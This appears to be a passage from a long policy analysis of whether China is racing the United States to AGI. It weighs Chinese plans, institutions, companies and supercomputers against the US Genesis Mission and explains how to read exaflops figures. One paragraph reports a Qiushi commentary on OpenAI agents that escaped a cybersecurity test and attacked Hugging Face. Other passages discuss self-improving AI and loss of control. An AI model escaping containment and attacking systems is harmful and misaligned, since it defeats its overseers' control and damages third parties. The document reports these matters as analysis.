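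The debate is now more than a year and a half old, and ChinaTalk warned that its conclusion might not last. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) still concluded that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

### Who gains from the race story

Many sceptics add that powerful people, including defence contractors, benefit when Americans believe in a race. Transformer reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Palantir, a data analysis company whose chief executive also warns of Chinese dominance, has won defence contracts worth up to $10 billion.

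Technology companies also use the race to oppose regulation. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". According to Responsible Statecraft, the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers who favour regulation change their position when he brings up China. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the head of a technology trade group who called a ten-year ban on state AI laws "important in the race against China". Politicians in both parties also talk about beating China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Senate hearing at which Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, both did so.

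Some of the money goes directly into politics. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can raise unlimited sums to influence elections. It had raised over $100 million by the spring of 2026, and it opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, which raised a record $239 million.

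These payments show that the companies had a stake in policy and were willing to spend on it, but not that talk of China won any particular contract or vote. The companies also disagree about what the race requires. In Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), Dario Amodei of Anthropic described selling advanced chips to China as "mortgaging our future", while Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, saw an opportunity to spread American technology. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, and AMD would like to sell to them.

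Funding is a poor guide to what researchers conclude. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The foundation has also funded CSET, which published the Wuhan study, and RAND, which published Chan's study.

Beijing has an interest in playing down any AGI ambitions, because the case for US export controls and the trade blacklist would weaken if Congress came to believe that China only wanted better factories. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, found that these two measures had become the main Chinese grievances. Chinese state media regularly dismiss American warnings about China's technology as hype. ChinaTalk's Skeptic cites Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's assurance that China will not engage in "unrestrained international competition", but the Believer calls this diplomatic rhetoric,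 and it may be.

A speaker's motive matters because a claim is informative only if the speaker would probably not have made it had it been false. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Beijing is racing to AGI. If a lobbyist would say so with 90 per cent probability if it were true and 80 per cent if it were false, hearing the lobbyist say it should raise that estimate only to about 33 per cent. If the probabilities for an analyst were 60 and 10 per cent, the analyst's statement should raise it to 72 per cent. The lobbyist's statement provides almost no evidence, but it does not make the claim less likely. If Sam Altman's 2017 story of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" was a sales pitch, that is a reason to disregard the story, but it is not evidence that there was no such project.

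By the same test, China's internal instructions are better evidence of the government's aims than its statements to foreigners. A vice premier can reassure an international audience without spending anything. Telling every province to put AI into hospitals and factories would be an expensive cover story, because Beijing would have to pay for the work.

### Whether Beijing could turn to AGI later

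The main reply to the sceptics is that they describe China's current policy, which could change. Aschenbrenner allowed for this in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, where he wrote of what could happen "if and when" the Party mobilises. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Chinese AI policy as moving in cycles, and considers DeepSeek's breakthrough the start of a new phase. The 2017 plan came only two months after AlphaGo's victory. US policy has also changed quickly in the past. The government made its first grant for uranium research, of $6,000, less than three years before Groves took over the Manhattan Project.

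Adoption also provides much of what an AGI programme would need, including data centres, power supplies and experienced engineers. Chan himself calls China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips "Manhattan Project-like". Beijing could seek self-sufficiency for economic reasons and later use the chips for AGI.

A sceptic can fairly answer that the same is true of any government with a large AI industry, and that Beijing might pursue AGI later without pursuing it now. But American policymakers have to consider the next several years as well as the present. If, for illustration, the chance that Beijing turns to AGI were 10 per cent in any given year, the chance that it would do so within five years would be about 41 per cent. The sceptics could therefore be right about Beijing's current aims and still offer limited reassurance about the next few years.

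Beijing might also prefer to follow closely rather than lead. Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question* summarises a Chinese argument that the country should aim for rough parity in the most urgent areas instead of trying to crush its opponent. That is one commentator's advice and not official policy, but it could make sense if AI advances are easy to copy, as Arbel and Tokson argue they are. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and revealed little about how it worked, but four months later DeepSeek released R1, which used the same general approach.

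Following the leader would be a much worse strategy for China if recursive self-improvement let the leader pull away permanently. Arbel and Tokson doubt that it would, because shortages of hardware and electricity would slow the leader while others caught up. Chinese officials who shared that doubt would have little reason to switch from promoting AI adoption to a crash programme to build AGI. Even without an American project, they would have a strong reason to switch if they came to agree with Aschenbrenner that the leader would pull away.

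ChinaTalk suggests watching for the government or major investors to start concentrating resources while changing how they talk about AI in public. Concentrating resources would be the stronger sign, because officials can quickly change what they say, but to assemble a large cluster they would have to take chips from companies and provinces that are competing for them.

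## What Chinese documents, institutions and companies show about AGI aims

Chinese officials take their instructions largely from published plans, so unless a decision to build AGI was secret, it would probably appear in those plans with a deadline, funding or an agency in charge.

### The plans

The State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017 called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major theoretical breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also set a target for the size of the industry at each date. The 2030 target was a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan a year, about $150 billion at the time, and related industries worth 10 trillion yuan. These were targets for output, and the plan had no budget of its own. The State Council told agencies to draw on existing funds and gave the market the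 leading role in allocating resources.

The plan includes general AI in a list of basic research topics, where the planners called for mathematical models of "data-driven" general AI. It sets no deadline for this work, and the list also includes topics such as decision-making with incomplete information. Four months later, the science ministry chose companies to lead national AI platforms and divided the work by use. Baidu got self-driving cars, Alibaba city management, Tencent medical imaging and iFlytek speech. Dividing the work this way makes more sense for spreading AI through an economy than for pursuing general intelligence.

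The Politburo used the term *tongyong rengong zhineng* (general AI) at a meeting about the economy in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its members called for attention to the technology's development, a good environment for innovation and precautions against the risks. This is probably the most senior endorsement of general AI on the public record, but it set no deadline and named no agency.

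It is also unclear whether the Politburo meant AGI or general-purpose AI. A month after the meeting, Beijing's city government issued measures to promote *tongyong rengong zhineng*. It gave large language models as an example and wanted them used in hospitals, banks and government offices. The city's officials were writing about a kind of product that already existed, although a translator could reasonably put "AGI" in the title.

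Chinese writers have a separate term for superintelligence, *chaoji rengong zhineng*, which is closer than "general AI" to what the USCC calls AGI. Peng Fei, a commentator for the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, contrasted the two in January 2026 and remarked on how enthusiastically people discuss general AI.

The AI+ initiative of August 2025 has firmer deadlines. The Russian newspaper *Vedomosti* reported that the State Council wants AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70 per cent penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The State Council divided the work into fields such as science, industry, consumption and public services, and made the national planning agency responsible for coordination. It also encouraged developers to explore several technical paths in basic model research, which leaves room for work on AGI, but it set no AGI target. Officials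 can meet the penetration targets by getting more people to use existing AI, and training a far more capable model that only a few researchers used would contribute almost nothing to them.

The government published the 15th Five-Year Plan, which guides policy until 2030, in March 2026. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) observed that it is the first since the current kind of AI became popular and since the United States restricted chip exports. It was therefore a natural place to announce a new direction. Yang Jianlei, writing in *Red Flag Manuscript*, a Party theory magazine, quotes a passage on AI in which the planners say they want to extend AI+ by using China's data, its complete industrial system and its many possible applications. They aim to raise productivity and improve government.

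The Party's Central Committee had adopted proposals for this plan in October 2025. It told officials there to seize the high ground in the industrial application of AI. It also called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in certain core technologies, such as integrated circuits, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. Advanced AI models were not among the examples. The Central Committee did name embodied AI as an industry of the future, alongside industries such as quantum technology and nuclear fusion.

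Yang's article gives an idea of how the Party explains this policy to its own members. Yang describes AI as a new tool of production, warns against seeing it as "digital life", and thinks China should find a cheaper route than the Western habit of using ever more chips and electricity. But Yang also admits that foreigners still control the supply of high-end training chips, so this preference may partly be a response to a shortage. Yang was one of three scholars the magazine invited to discuss AI, and the article isn't policy, although the editors evidently thought it suitable for Party readers.

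### Xi's speeches to the Politburo

Xi has led two Politburo study sessions on AI, in October 2018 and April 2025. Yu Xiaohui, who runs a government research academy for information technology, mentioned both in the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* in May 2026 and wrote that Xi treats faster AI development as a strategic question for the country. At the 2025 session, Xi acknowledged China's weaknesses in basic theory and core technology. He told officials to concentrate on advanced chips and basic software, build AI systems that China fully controls, and put applications first.

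Xi was more urgent in January 2026, when he told the Politburo to "adopt extraordinary measures" to obtain core technologies and to end the foreign "chokehold" on future industries as fast as possible. Buckley and Barnes quote the speech in a New York Times report of November 2026. The wording closely follows the Central Committee's proposals. Xi therefore seems to want something like a crash effort, but for technologies that foreign governments can withhold from China, above all chips. He may want those chips to build AGI, but he would also need them only to put AI into every factory and make sure that Washington could not switch it off.

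Xi's public speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026 is weaker evidence, since he was addressing foreigners as well as Chinese officials. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* translates a passage in which he said AI must always remain "under human control". He also compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. Two days later, a commentator on *Qiushi*'s website explained the comparison, attributing speed to China's own innovation, its industrial base and the use of AI in many settings, without mentioning AGI.

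Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, describes Xi's view in a way that fits the plans well. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson 2026), a collection of interviews with specialists, he says AI is now by far the technology that China's leaders care about most, but that Xi sees it as something to add to many other industries. People in the United States, by contrast, tend to interpret each new development by asking whether AGI is close.

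### The Central Science and Technology Commission

A national AGI programme would need a body that could give orders to ministries, companies and laboratories. The obvious candidate is the Central Science and Technology Commission, which the Party created in 2023 and which ranks above the ministries. Its head is Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and long-time aide to Xi who sits on the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest decision-making body. The science ministry does the commission's staff work.

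Buckley and Barnes report that the commission coordinates China's effort to overcome Western restrictions on technology. Its budget and plans are secret, and the Chinese press rarely mentions it. Christopher Johnson, a former CIA analyst, told them it had become an engine of Xi's plans to make China the world leader in technology. In May 2026 Ding visited sites that will be part of a national AI computing network, and called computing power a major indicator of national strength.

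Ding probably has more political authority than General Groves had over the Manhattan Project. But Groves had a single goal, while Ding's commission is responsible for all of science and technology, including quantum computing, biotechnology and chips. Beijing could therefore run an AGI programme through the commission without creating a new agency. Nobody has published evidence that Ding has started one. The commission does not publish any of its plans, so outsiders can infer very little from its silence about AGI.

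The commission can coordinate the chip effort without directing a project to build AGI. It could spend years helping Huawei and its suppliers make better accelerators while leaving companies to decide which models to train on them.

### The security ministry's campaign for chips

Buckley and Barnes describe a team at the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, that works on overcoming export controls. The minister, Chen Yixin, set up the team, and it reports directly to him. It helps Chinese companies acquire advanced chips and smuggle them into China, and it gathers intelligence about the chip industry and its suppliers. Current and former officials from governments in Asia, Europe and the United States said the campaign had been under way for at least two years.

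These officials spoke anonymously, and some of their governments have an interest in stricter controls. Chen has not confirmed the smuggling, but he has confirmed the priority. In a Party journal in April 2026, he called for a deeper "struggle against blockades" and for China to solve the problem of technologies it cannot buy or get by asking.

The allegation that the ministry was working with the businesswoman Alice Huang to spy on Jensen Huang, until recently Nvidia's chief executive, is less certain. China denies it. Mint quotes Nigel Inkster, a former director of operations at the British intelligence service MI6, as saying that nobody has offered solid evidence either way. The argument that China has a state campaign to get chips does not depend on this allegation.

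If the anonymous officials are right, the campaign proves that China's government gives high priority to getting advanced chips and will break other countries' laws to do it. It doesn't prove that the government has an AGI project, because a spy agency would have reason to go after chips without one. Chinese companies want chips to serve customers as well as to train models, the armed forces want them for military research, and the AI+ targets would require a lot of computing power even if models stopped improving.

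The campaign is consistent with Beijing's decision to limit legal imports of Nvidia's H200 if the government's main concern is to build up its own chip industry. Intelligence about foreign suppliers helps Chinese chipmakers, while large legal imports take away their customers. Smuggling finished chips for companies to use fits this explanation less well, and suggests that Beijing also wants more computing power now. The destination of the smuggled chips would be more informative than their number. If Chen's team were sending them all to one laboratory, that would be evidence of a state project, but the officials described help for Chinese companies in general.

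In September, Chen wrote that advances in machine learning were "directly threatening" China's political and ideological security, Mint reported. His examples of new cybersecurity threats included Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. A minister who fears these American models would probably like China to have equivalents. Keeping up with the frontier in cyber capabilities is a narrower aim than AGI, though the same large models would serve both.

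### The *Qiushi* article on an "intelligence explosion"

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi* published an article warning that AI might undergo an "intelligence explosion", develop goals that conflict with what people expect of it and threaten human survival. American researchers use "intelligence explosion" to mean runaway recursive self-improvement. *Qiushi* is the journal in which the Central Committee explains its thinking to Party members, so the article attracted attention abroad.

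jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, collected the reactions. Matt Sheehan considered it the strongest language about a threat to human existence to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. Others could read it as the journal's own opinion and not as a change in policy, and the article did not call for AI development to slow down. There is a problem of translation here too. The phrase in the article, *zhineng baofa*, can mean an "intelligence explosion", but some Chinese readers take it as a looser "intelligence burst", a rapid spread or growth of AI with no suggestion that it improves itself.

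The readings of its authority are partly compatible. *Qiushi* prints speeches by Xi as well as essays by officials and scholars, and the essays carry much less weight. The editors are unlikely to have printed a claim about human extinction that they expected the leadership to reject, but publication in *Qiushi* doesn't oblige anyone to act on a view. Evidence of a policy shift would have to be stronger, such as Xi using the phrase himself or a ministry issuing rules on AI that improves itself.

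The article also followed a shift in earlier commentaries. In mid-July, a commentary under the journal's pen name Wen Ping was still about how to keep technology a human tool. Nine days later, Zhong Yan wrote on *Qiushi*'s website about the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI agents that had escaped from a cybersecurity test. Zhong described the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns the whole planet into them. Zhong also reported Yann LeCun's view that such fears are exaggerated, but concluded that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk. Zhong recommended better governance alongside continued development, and blamed the incident partly on America's market-led approach, so part of the purpose was to criticise a rival.

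The *Qiushi* article weakens one of the sceptics' arguments against the race claim. If Party writers take runaway self-improvement seriously, it is harder to maintain that officials in Beijing regard AGI as an American fantasy. But that would not show that they want to build it. Leaders who expected an intelligence explosion might conclude that China had to get there first, as Aschenbrenner predicted, or look for a way to stop anyone from getting there. The article called for neither a race nor a pause.

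### What the companies want

The evidence about companies is much clearer. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his goal was AGI. Thompson cites a leaked transcript of a private investor meeting in May 2026 that showed Liang was still devoted to it. Founders exaggerate to investors too, but Liang has said much the same in public and in private, two years apart.

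Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further in September 2025. He told the company's annual technology conference that AGI was certain but only a starting point, and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence that could improve itself. He said AI first learns from people, then acts on its own to assist them, and finally surpasses them by learning directly from the world and rewriting its own methods. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, and Wu said it would spend more. He was also selling cloud computing to his audience, and most of that infrastructure will serve paying customers.

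During 2026 Chinese developers began to talk more about recursive self-improvement. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that they were trying to close the gap with Anthropic. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu (also called Z.ai), describes self-improvement as a critical path to AGI but warns that it would make human oversight harder, according to *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026). Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea", as jacquesthibs reports.

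CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026) describes *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September report by researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies. At the fifth and highest stage, an AI system would govern its own improvement with no human intervention. The report is a research agenda, and neither the government nor any company has committed to following it. But it is a sign that interest in the software route to AGI now extends beyond a few founders. Many Chinese scientists had previously expected AGI to come through embodiment.

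Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese companies are more serious about AGI and self-improvement than most observers believe, and called himself an outlier for thinking so. He pointed out that Moonshot's stated goals are AGI and globalisation. He and Sheehan could easily both be right, because Chorzempa was talking about companies and Sheehan about China's political leadership. jacquesthibs thinks the companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence; Wu's speech is an exception.

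Wanting AGI is also different from trying to reach it first. Chorzempa describes the Chinese laboratories as "fast followers", which hope to build on American solutions to the hardest problems of safety and security. Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, said something similar about research in general at AGI-Next, a Beijing conference in January. In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), he says Chinese teams can quickly reproduce and improve a method once somebody has shown that it works, but too few people will bet on an unproven one. In the Party magazine, Yang made the same complaint about China's "following" style of innovation. If they are right, Chinese companies are unlikely to reach AGI first but might reach it soon after an American company does.

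These statements are strong evidence of the companies' aims but weak evidence of the state's. OpenAI also says its goal is AGI, and that doesn't prove the US government has an AGI programme. Beijing has more power over its companies than Washington has over American ones, so its tolerance of their aims is slightly stronger evidence of its own. The evidence would be much stronger if officials began to treat the companies' best models as state assets. A possible sign of this came in July, when Reuters reported, as ChinaTalk notes, that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Such limits would show that Beijing saw the models as strategically important or dangerous, but they would not give officials control over what the companies trained next.

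### Institutes with state backing

State-backed institutes are the best evidence that public money in China goes to AGI research. Zhu Songchun directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which opened in 2020 with support from the city government. The term *tongyong* is ambiguous, but Zhu has explained that he wants a system that can handle an unlimited range of tasks and set new ones for itself. In January 2024 the institute presented Tong Tong, a simulated child that it compared to a three- or four-year-old. BIGAI also hosts a state key laboratory of general AI, a status that the national government grants to research centres it considers important.

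The Wuhan project that CSET studied is similar, and shows that state bodies are prepared to test these ideas on a city. The Chinese state therefore has some interest in AGI. It pays for research that aims at it, and some of the researchers have good access to officials. But governments pay for many kinds of ambitious research without organising the country around them. China has spent heavily on nuclear fusion for decades, for example, and its fusion institutes say openly that they want to build a working reactor. To show that AGI has a higher status than fusion, one would need evidence that the AGI institutes are getting chips and staff on the scale of the leading companies, or that someone is coordinating their work with that of DeepSeek and Alibaba.

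The table shows how far each item supports the first two parts of the race claim, aim and organisation, and notes which items are evidence of something else.

| Item | Part of the claim it bears on | How strongly it supports that part |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 AI plan | Aim | Weakly. General AI is one research topic; the targets concern leadership and the size of the industry. |
| Politburo statement of April 2023 | Aim | Weakly to moderately. The endorsement is senior, but the term is ambiguous and there is no deadline. |
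| AI+ initiative | Aim | Slightly against. Its targets reward the use of existing AI. |
| 15th Five-Year Plan and the proposals for it | Aim | Weakly. The proposals reserve "extraordinary measures" for chips and other core technologies. |
| Xi's Politburo speeches | Aim | Weakly for AGI; strongly for self-sufficiency in chips. |
| Central Science and Technology Commission | Organisation | Moderately for the ability to run a programme; weakly for the existence of one. |
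| Ministry of State Security chip campaign | Means | Strongly for the priority of chips; very weakly for an AGI project. |
| *Qiushi* article | Aim | Weakly. Party writers take an intelligence explosion seriously, but the article sets no goal of causing one. |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Tencent | Aim | Strongly for the companies' own interest in AGI or self-improving AI; weakly for the state's. |
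| BIGAI and the Wuhan project | Aim and organisation | Moderately for state-funded research on AGI; weakly for a national programme. |

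## What the two governments' supercomputing programmes have built

A government directing an AGI programme would need a machine able to train a frontier model, and someone with the authority to reserve it for that work. China and the United States are both building and publicising very large computers, but most of these serve scientists or a wide mix of users. Neither government has announced one whose main purpose is to train a general model. The size of the two efforts is harder to judge, because officials describe it in exaflops, and honest figures for the same chips can differ by a factor of ten or more.

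### China's network and its largest machines

China's main programme is a network of data centres. In 2022 the national planning agency approved eight computing hubs and ten clusters of data centres, partly to move work from the crowded east to inland provinces with cheaper land and electricity. Before that, provinces and cities had mostly built data centres for their own use, which created what Global Times (2026), a Party-owned newspaper, calls "computing islands", with scattered resources and inconsistent standards. The central government wants to connect these islands through the national integrated computing network, which it now lists with water systems and power grids as major infrastructure.

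The network depends on a platform that monitors data centres and directs work to them. Global Times reports that the platform has connected to around 70 per cent of the country's AI computing resources. HK01, a Hong Kong news site, puts the share at over 60 per cent for computing of all kinds in *中國首個全國產10萬卡AI超集群投用 算力相當全人類計算200年*, its account of a state television report, and says the platform was still in trial operation in August. Connecting a data centre to the platform does not transfer it to the state. A planning official told state television that the network would bring 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment by 2030, mainly from outside the government. The platform would help Beijing find accelerators if it ever decided to concentrate them for an AGI project.

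China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology publishes a national total for intelligent computing capacity. TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) reports that the total was 2,185 exaflops at the end of June 2026, up 177 per cent in a year, and that 52 facilities had more than 10,000 accelerators each. The ministry is aiming for 9,800 exaflops by 2030 and wants some clusters of 100,000 accelerators or more. That would require capacity to grow by about 40 per cent a year, much more slowly than in the past year. Chinese planners may have picked a number they expect to beat, but it does not look like the target of a government preparing a crash programme. The same plan calls for 3.8 trillion yuan ($566 billion) of investment in information infrastructure generally, so not all of it should be counted as AI spending.

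The science ministry guided the National Supercomputing Internet, a separate and smaller network. According to ECNS's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026), it gives universities, research institutes and small companies remote access to more than 200,000 GPUs and 3 million CPU cores. Its core node in Zhengzhou, central China, houses Sugon 8000, China's first cluster of 100,000 domestically made accelerators.

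Sugon, which built the cluster, grew out of an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and trades on the Shanghai stock exchange. Feng (2026) describes the network as state-backed. The Zhengzhou site had more than 30,000 accelerators when trials began in February and 60,000 in April, and Sugon declared the full cluster complete on 10 July. Li Bin, its chief designer, told Global Times that it holds 1,500 tonnes of hardware and more than 1,600 kilometres of cable in 2,000 square metres. The processors sit in a liquid that boils and carries away their heat, so cooling and other overheads add only about 4 per cent to the electricity the computers use.

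The machine also tested whether China could build such a cluster without foreign suppliers. The US put Sugon on its trade blacklist in 2019, and the company says the chips, network, storage and cooling all come from Chinese firms. Xataka's *China acaba de reunir 100.000 aceleradores nacionales en un superclúster* noted in July that Sugon had not published full technical specifications and that 100,000 Chinese accelerators do not necessarily match 100,000 of Nvidia's.

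Most of the uses Sugon advertises are scientific or industrial. *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications* (Wang and Ma, 2026) reports that engineers have adapted more than 300 applications to the machine and that over 20 run on the full system. The ten that Sugon presented in October covered areas such as weather, crop breeding, energy exploration and the simulation of celestial bodies. In September, China's weather service and Sugon announced that the machine could produce a ten-day global forecast at 5-kilometre resolution in about an hour.

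Sugon 8000 also trains language models, but not on all its accelerators at once. Li told the *China Securities Journal* in July that leading Chinese developers had completed pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from bulk data, on about 10,000 accelerators. He regretted that no large model could yet run on 100,000, and said that using that many would hardly improve a model's performance until his engineers and the model developers had done more work together on the algorithms. Li estimated that if the whole machine ran finished models instead, it could meet 5 to 10 per cent of China's demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. That would be roughly 7 to 14 trillion tokens a day, based on China's use of about 140 trillion a day in March.

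China's other famous machine is LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen. In June 2026 it became the first Chinese machine since 2017 to lead the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). It uses only general-purpose processors designed in China, with no accelerators. Experts interviewed for Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) said its ranking may reveal more about Beijing's wish to show self-sufficiency than about China's position in AI.

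State-owned companies and city governments also have their own programmes. China Telecom, which is state-owned and trains its own language models, has opened a cluster of about 10,000 domestic accelerators in the Guangdong region. A China Telecom manager said the cluster could cut the training time for a trillion-parameter model from a year to about six months. This is one of the clearest cases of a Chinese state body building a machine to train large models, although it has only a tenth as many accelerators as Sugon 8000. The city of Beijing had 82 exaflops of AI computing in mid-2026 and plans to pass 130 exaflops by the end of the year. Deng (2026), in *China, long seen as the world’s factory*, links that expansion to the use of AI in traditional industries.

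### The Genesis Mission and the Energy Department's machines

The nearest American equivalent is the Genesis Mission. In November 2025, President Trump ordered the Energy Department to build a platform on which researchers could train scientific foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many tasks) and create AI agents to test hypotheses. The platform will connect supercomputers, laboratory equipment and datasets. According to the department's *Genesis Mission* page, the goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. The department runs the programme with its 17 national laboratories and the White House science office, and plans to open parts of the platform to outside researchers and companies.

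A month before the order, the department had announced four new AI machines. Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, is to get Equinox, with 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Solstice, with 100,000. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee is to get Lux and Discovery, which use chips from AMD. Lux was due in early 2026 and Equinox in the first half of that year, and Discovery is due in 2028. Under the AMD agreement, the department provides the site, the companies provide the machines and most of the capital, and both sides share the computing time.

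These will join three older machines that rank second to fourth in the TOP500. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, mainly simulates nuclear weapons so that the United States can maintain its stockpile without explosive tests. Researchers use Frontier and Aurora for civilian science.

Congress has set aside little money specifically for the Genesis Mission, and the Institute for Progress found that most of the mission's funding comes from the Department of Energy's ordinary science budget. Last year's tax and spending law added $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for the agency that manages nuclear weapons. The White House has requested $1.2 billion for 2027 to fund a new office of AI and quantum computing, which would support the mission and build more AI supercomputers. The House of Representatives signalled that it would not provide the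 extra money, and the Senate had not decided when the institute wrote.

At least 24 organisations have signed agreements with the department, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. Companies that join the mission's consortium are supposed to contribute computing power, expertise or access to models in return for access to government data and facilities. The institute expects many of the mission's 26 challenges to need specially built models because off-the-shelf language models won't be enough. It also advises the department to think carefully before building any new model, since companies have led in scientific AI so far. The government is therefore relying on companies for general models and adding scientific ones where it needs them.

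### How to read an exaflops figure

Precision makes the largest difference to an exaflops figure. 杨 (2026), in *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*, reported that a Huawei machine with 1,024 accelerators reaches 1 exaflops at 8 bits and 2 exaflops at 4 bits. Both figures are correct, and a reader can convert one to the other, but not if an announcement omits the precision.

Nvidia's announcement of Equinox and Solstice, for example, gave their combined speed as 2,200 exaflops of "AI performance". That is 20 petaflops for each of the 110,000 chips, which is what Nvidia claims for a Blackwell at 4 bits with "sparsity". Sparsity doubles the theoretical speed by skipping half the multiplications when enough of the numbers are zero, but most training runs cannot use it. At 16 bits and without sparsity, the two machines' combined speed is about 275 exaflops. The 2,200-exaflop figure is almost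 the same as the Chinese ministry's national total, so a careless reader could conclude that two American machines have as much compute as all of China.

It also matters whether the figure is a theoretical peak or a measured speed. LineShine's theoretical peak is 2.736 exaflops at 64 bits. On the TOP500's main test, which solves a huge system of equations, it reached 2.198 exaflops, or 80 per cent of that peak. A second test is closer to many real scientific programs because the processors spend much of their time waiting for data. LineShine ranked first in the world on that test with 0.022 exaflops, less than 1 per cent of its peak.

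AI training usually falls between the two. According to Tom's Hardware's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54-exaflops 'LineShine' supercomputer*, an earlier configuration of LineShine averaged 1.54 exaflops at 16-bit precision while training a model of satellite images. Its 40,960 processors had a combined peak of about 9.8 exaflops at that precision. If the run used all of them, it reached about 16 per cent of that peak. A well-run cluster of Nvidia chips reaches around 40 per cent of its own.

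A national total is also a poor guide to the capacity of any one machine. Sugon 8000 probably accounts for only about 2 per cent of the ministry's 2,185 exaflops. Such totals count all installed chips, whether or not anyone is using them. If customers were renting 70 per cent of the chips and each of these ran at 40 per cent of its peak, the country would be getting 28 per cent of the headline figure.

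The ministry's total would equal about 2.2 million H100s at 16-bit precision (0.99 petaflops a chip), but only 1.1 million at 8-bit precision.

TechNode, HK01 and China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) all report the total without stating the numerical precision used to count it. The precision is probably 16 bits, because the ministry counts floating-point operations and most Chinese accelerators sold before 2026 could do only whole-number arithmetic at 8 bits. The research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur, whose forecasts of Chinese AI computing are widely used, also count at 16 bits and arrive at totals of a similar size. This evidence is not conclusive, so 2.2 million is better treated as the upper end of a range than as a firm figure.

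The same arithmetic can show that a claim is impossible. Suppose someone reports that a Chinese cluster of 100,000 accelerators delivers 5,000 exaflops, which works out to 50 petaflops per chip. Nvidia claims 50 petaflops for Rubin, its newest chip, but only at 4 bits. The accelerators in Huawei's new machine reach about 2 petaflops at 4 bits, so no Chinese cluster of that size could come close to 5,000 exaflops at any precision normally used for AI.

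A plausible figure for Sugon 8000 is about 50 exaflops, based on two separate statements. Pandaily's *Sugon Unveils scaleX 10,000-GPU Supercluster* gives over 5 exaflops for an earlier Sugon system with 10,240 accelerators, or about half a petaflop each. An engineer told Chinese state television that one second of the new machine's peak output would take all of humanity 200 years, which implies about 52 exaflops if each of 8.2 billion people does one calculation a second. Neither statement gives the numerical precision, so 50 exaflops could equal about 50,000 H100s at 16 bits or about 25,000 at 8 bits.

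A claim of 5,000 exaflops could come from a translation mistake. Chinese writers often count in *yiyi*, which is 10^16, or a hundredth of an exa. Fifty exaflops is 5,000 *yiyi* operations a second, so a translator who took *yiyi* to mean "exa" would overstate the machine's speed a hundredfold. Deng's article on Beijing's computing power contains a similar error with units, defining a petaflop as a trillion calculations a second instead of a thousand trillion.

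### The claim that China has 6,000 times more compute than it reports

In April 2026 a much larger discrepancy made headlines. The ministry had just announced a national total of 1,882 exaflops. According to The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), a reprint of a South China Morning Post article, this was more than 6,000 times the computing power of the Chinese machines in the TOP500, which implies about 0.3 exaflops for those machines. The article said some experts saw the gap as a sign of a "dark pool" of compute.

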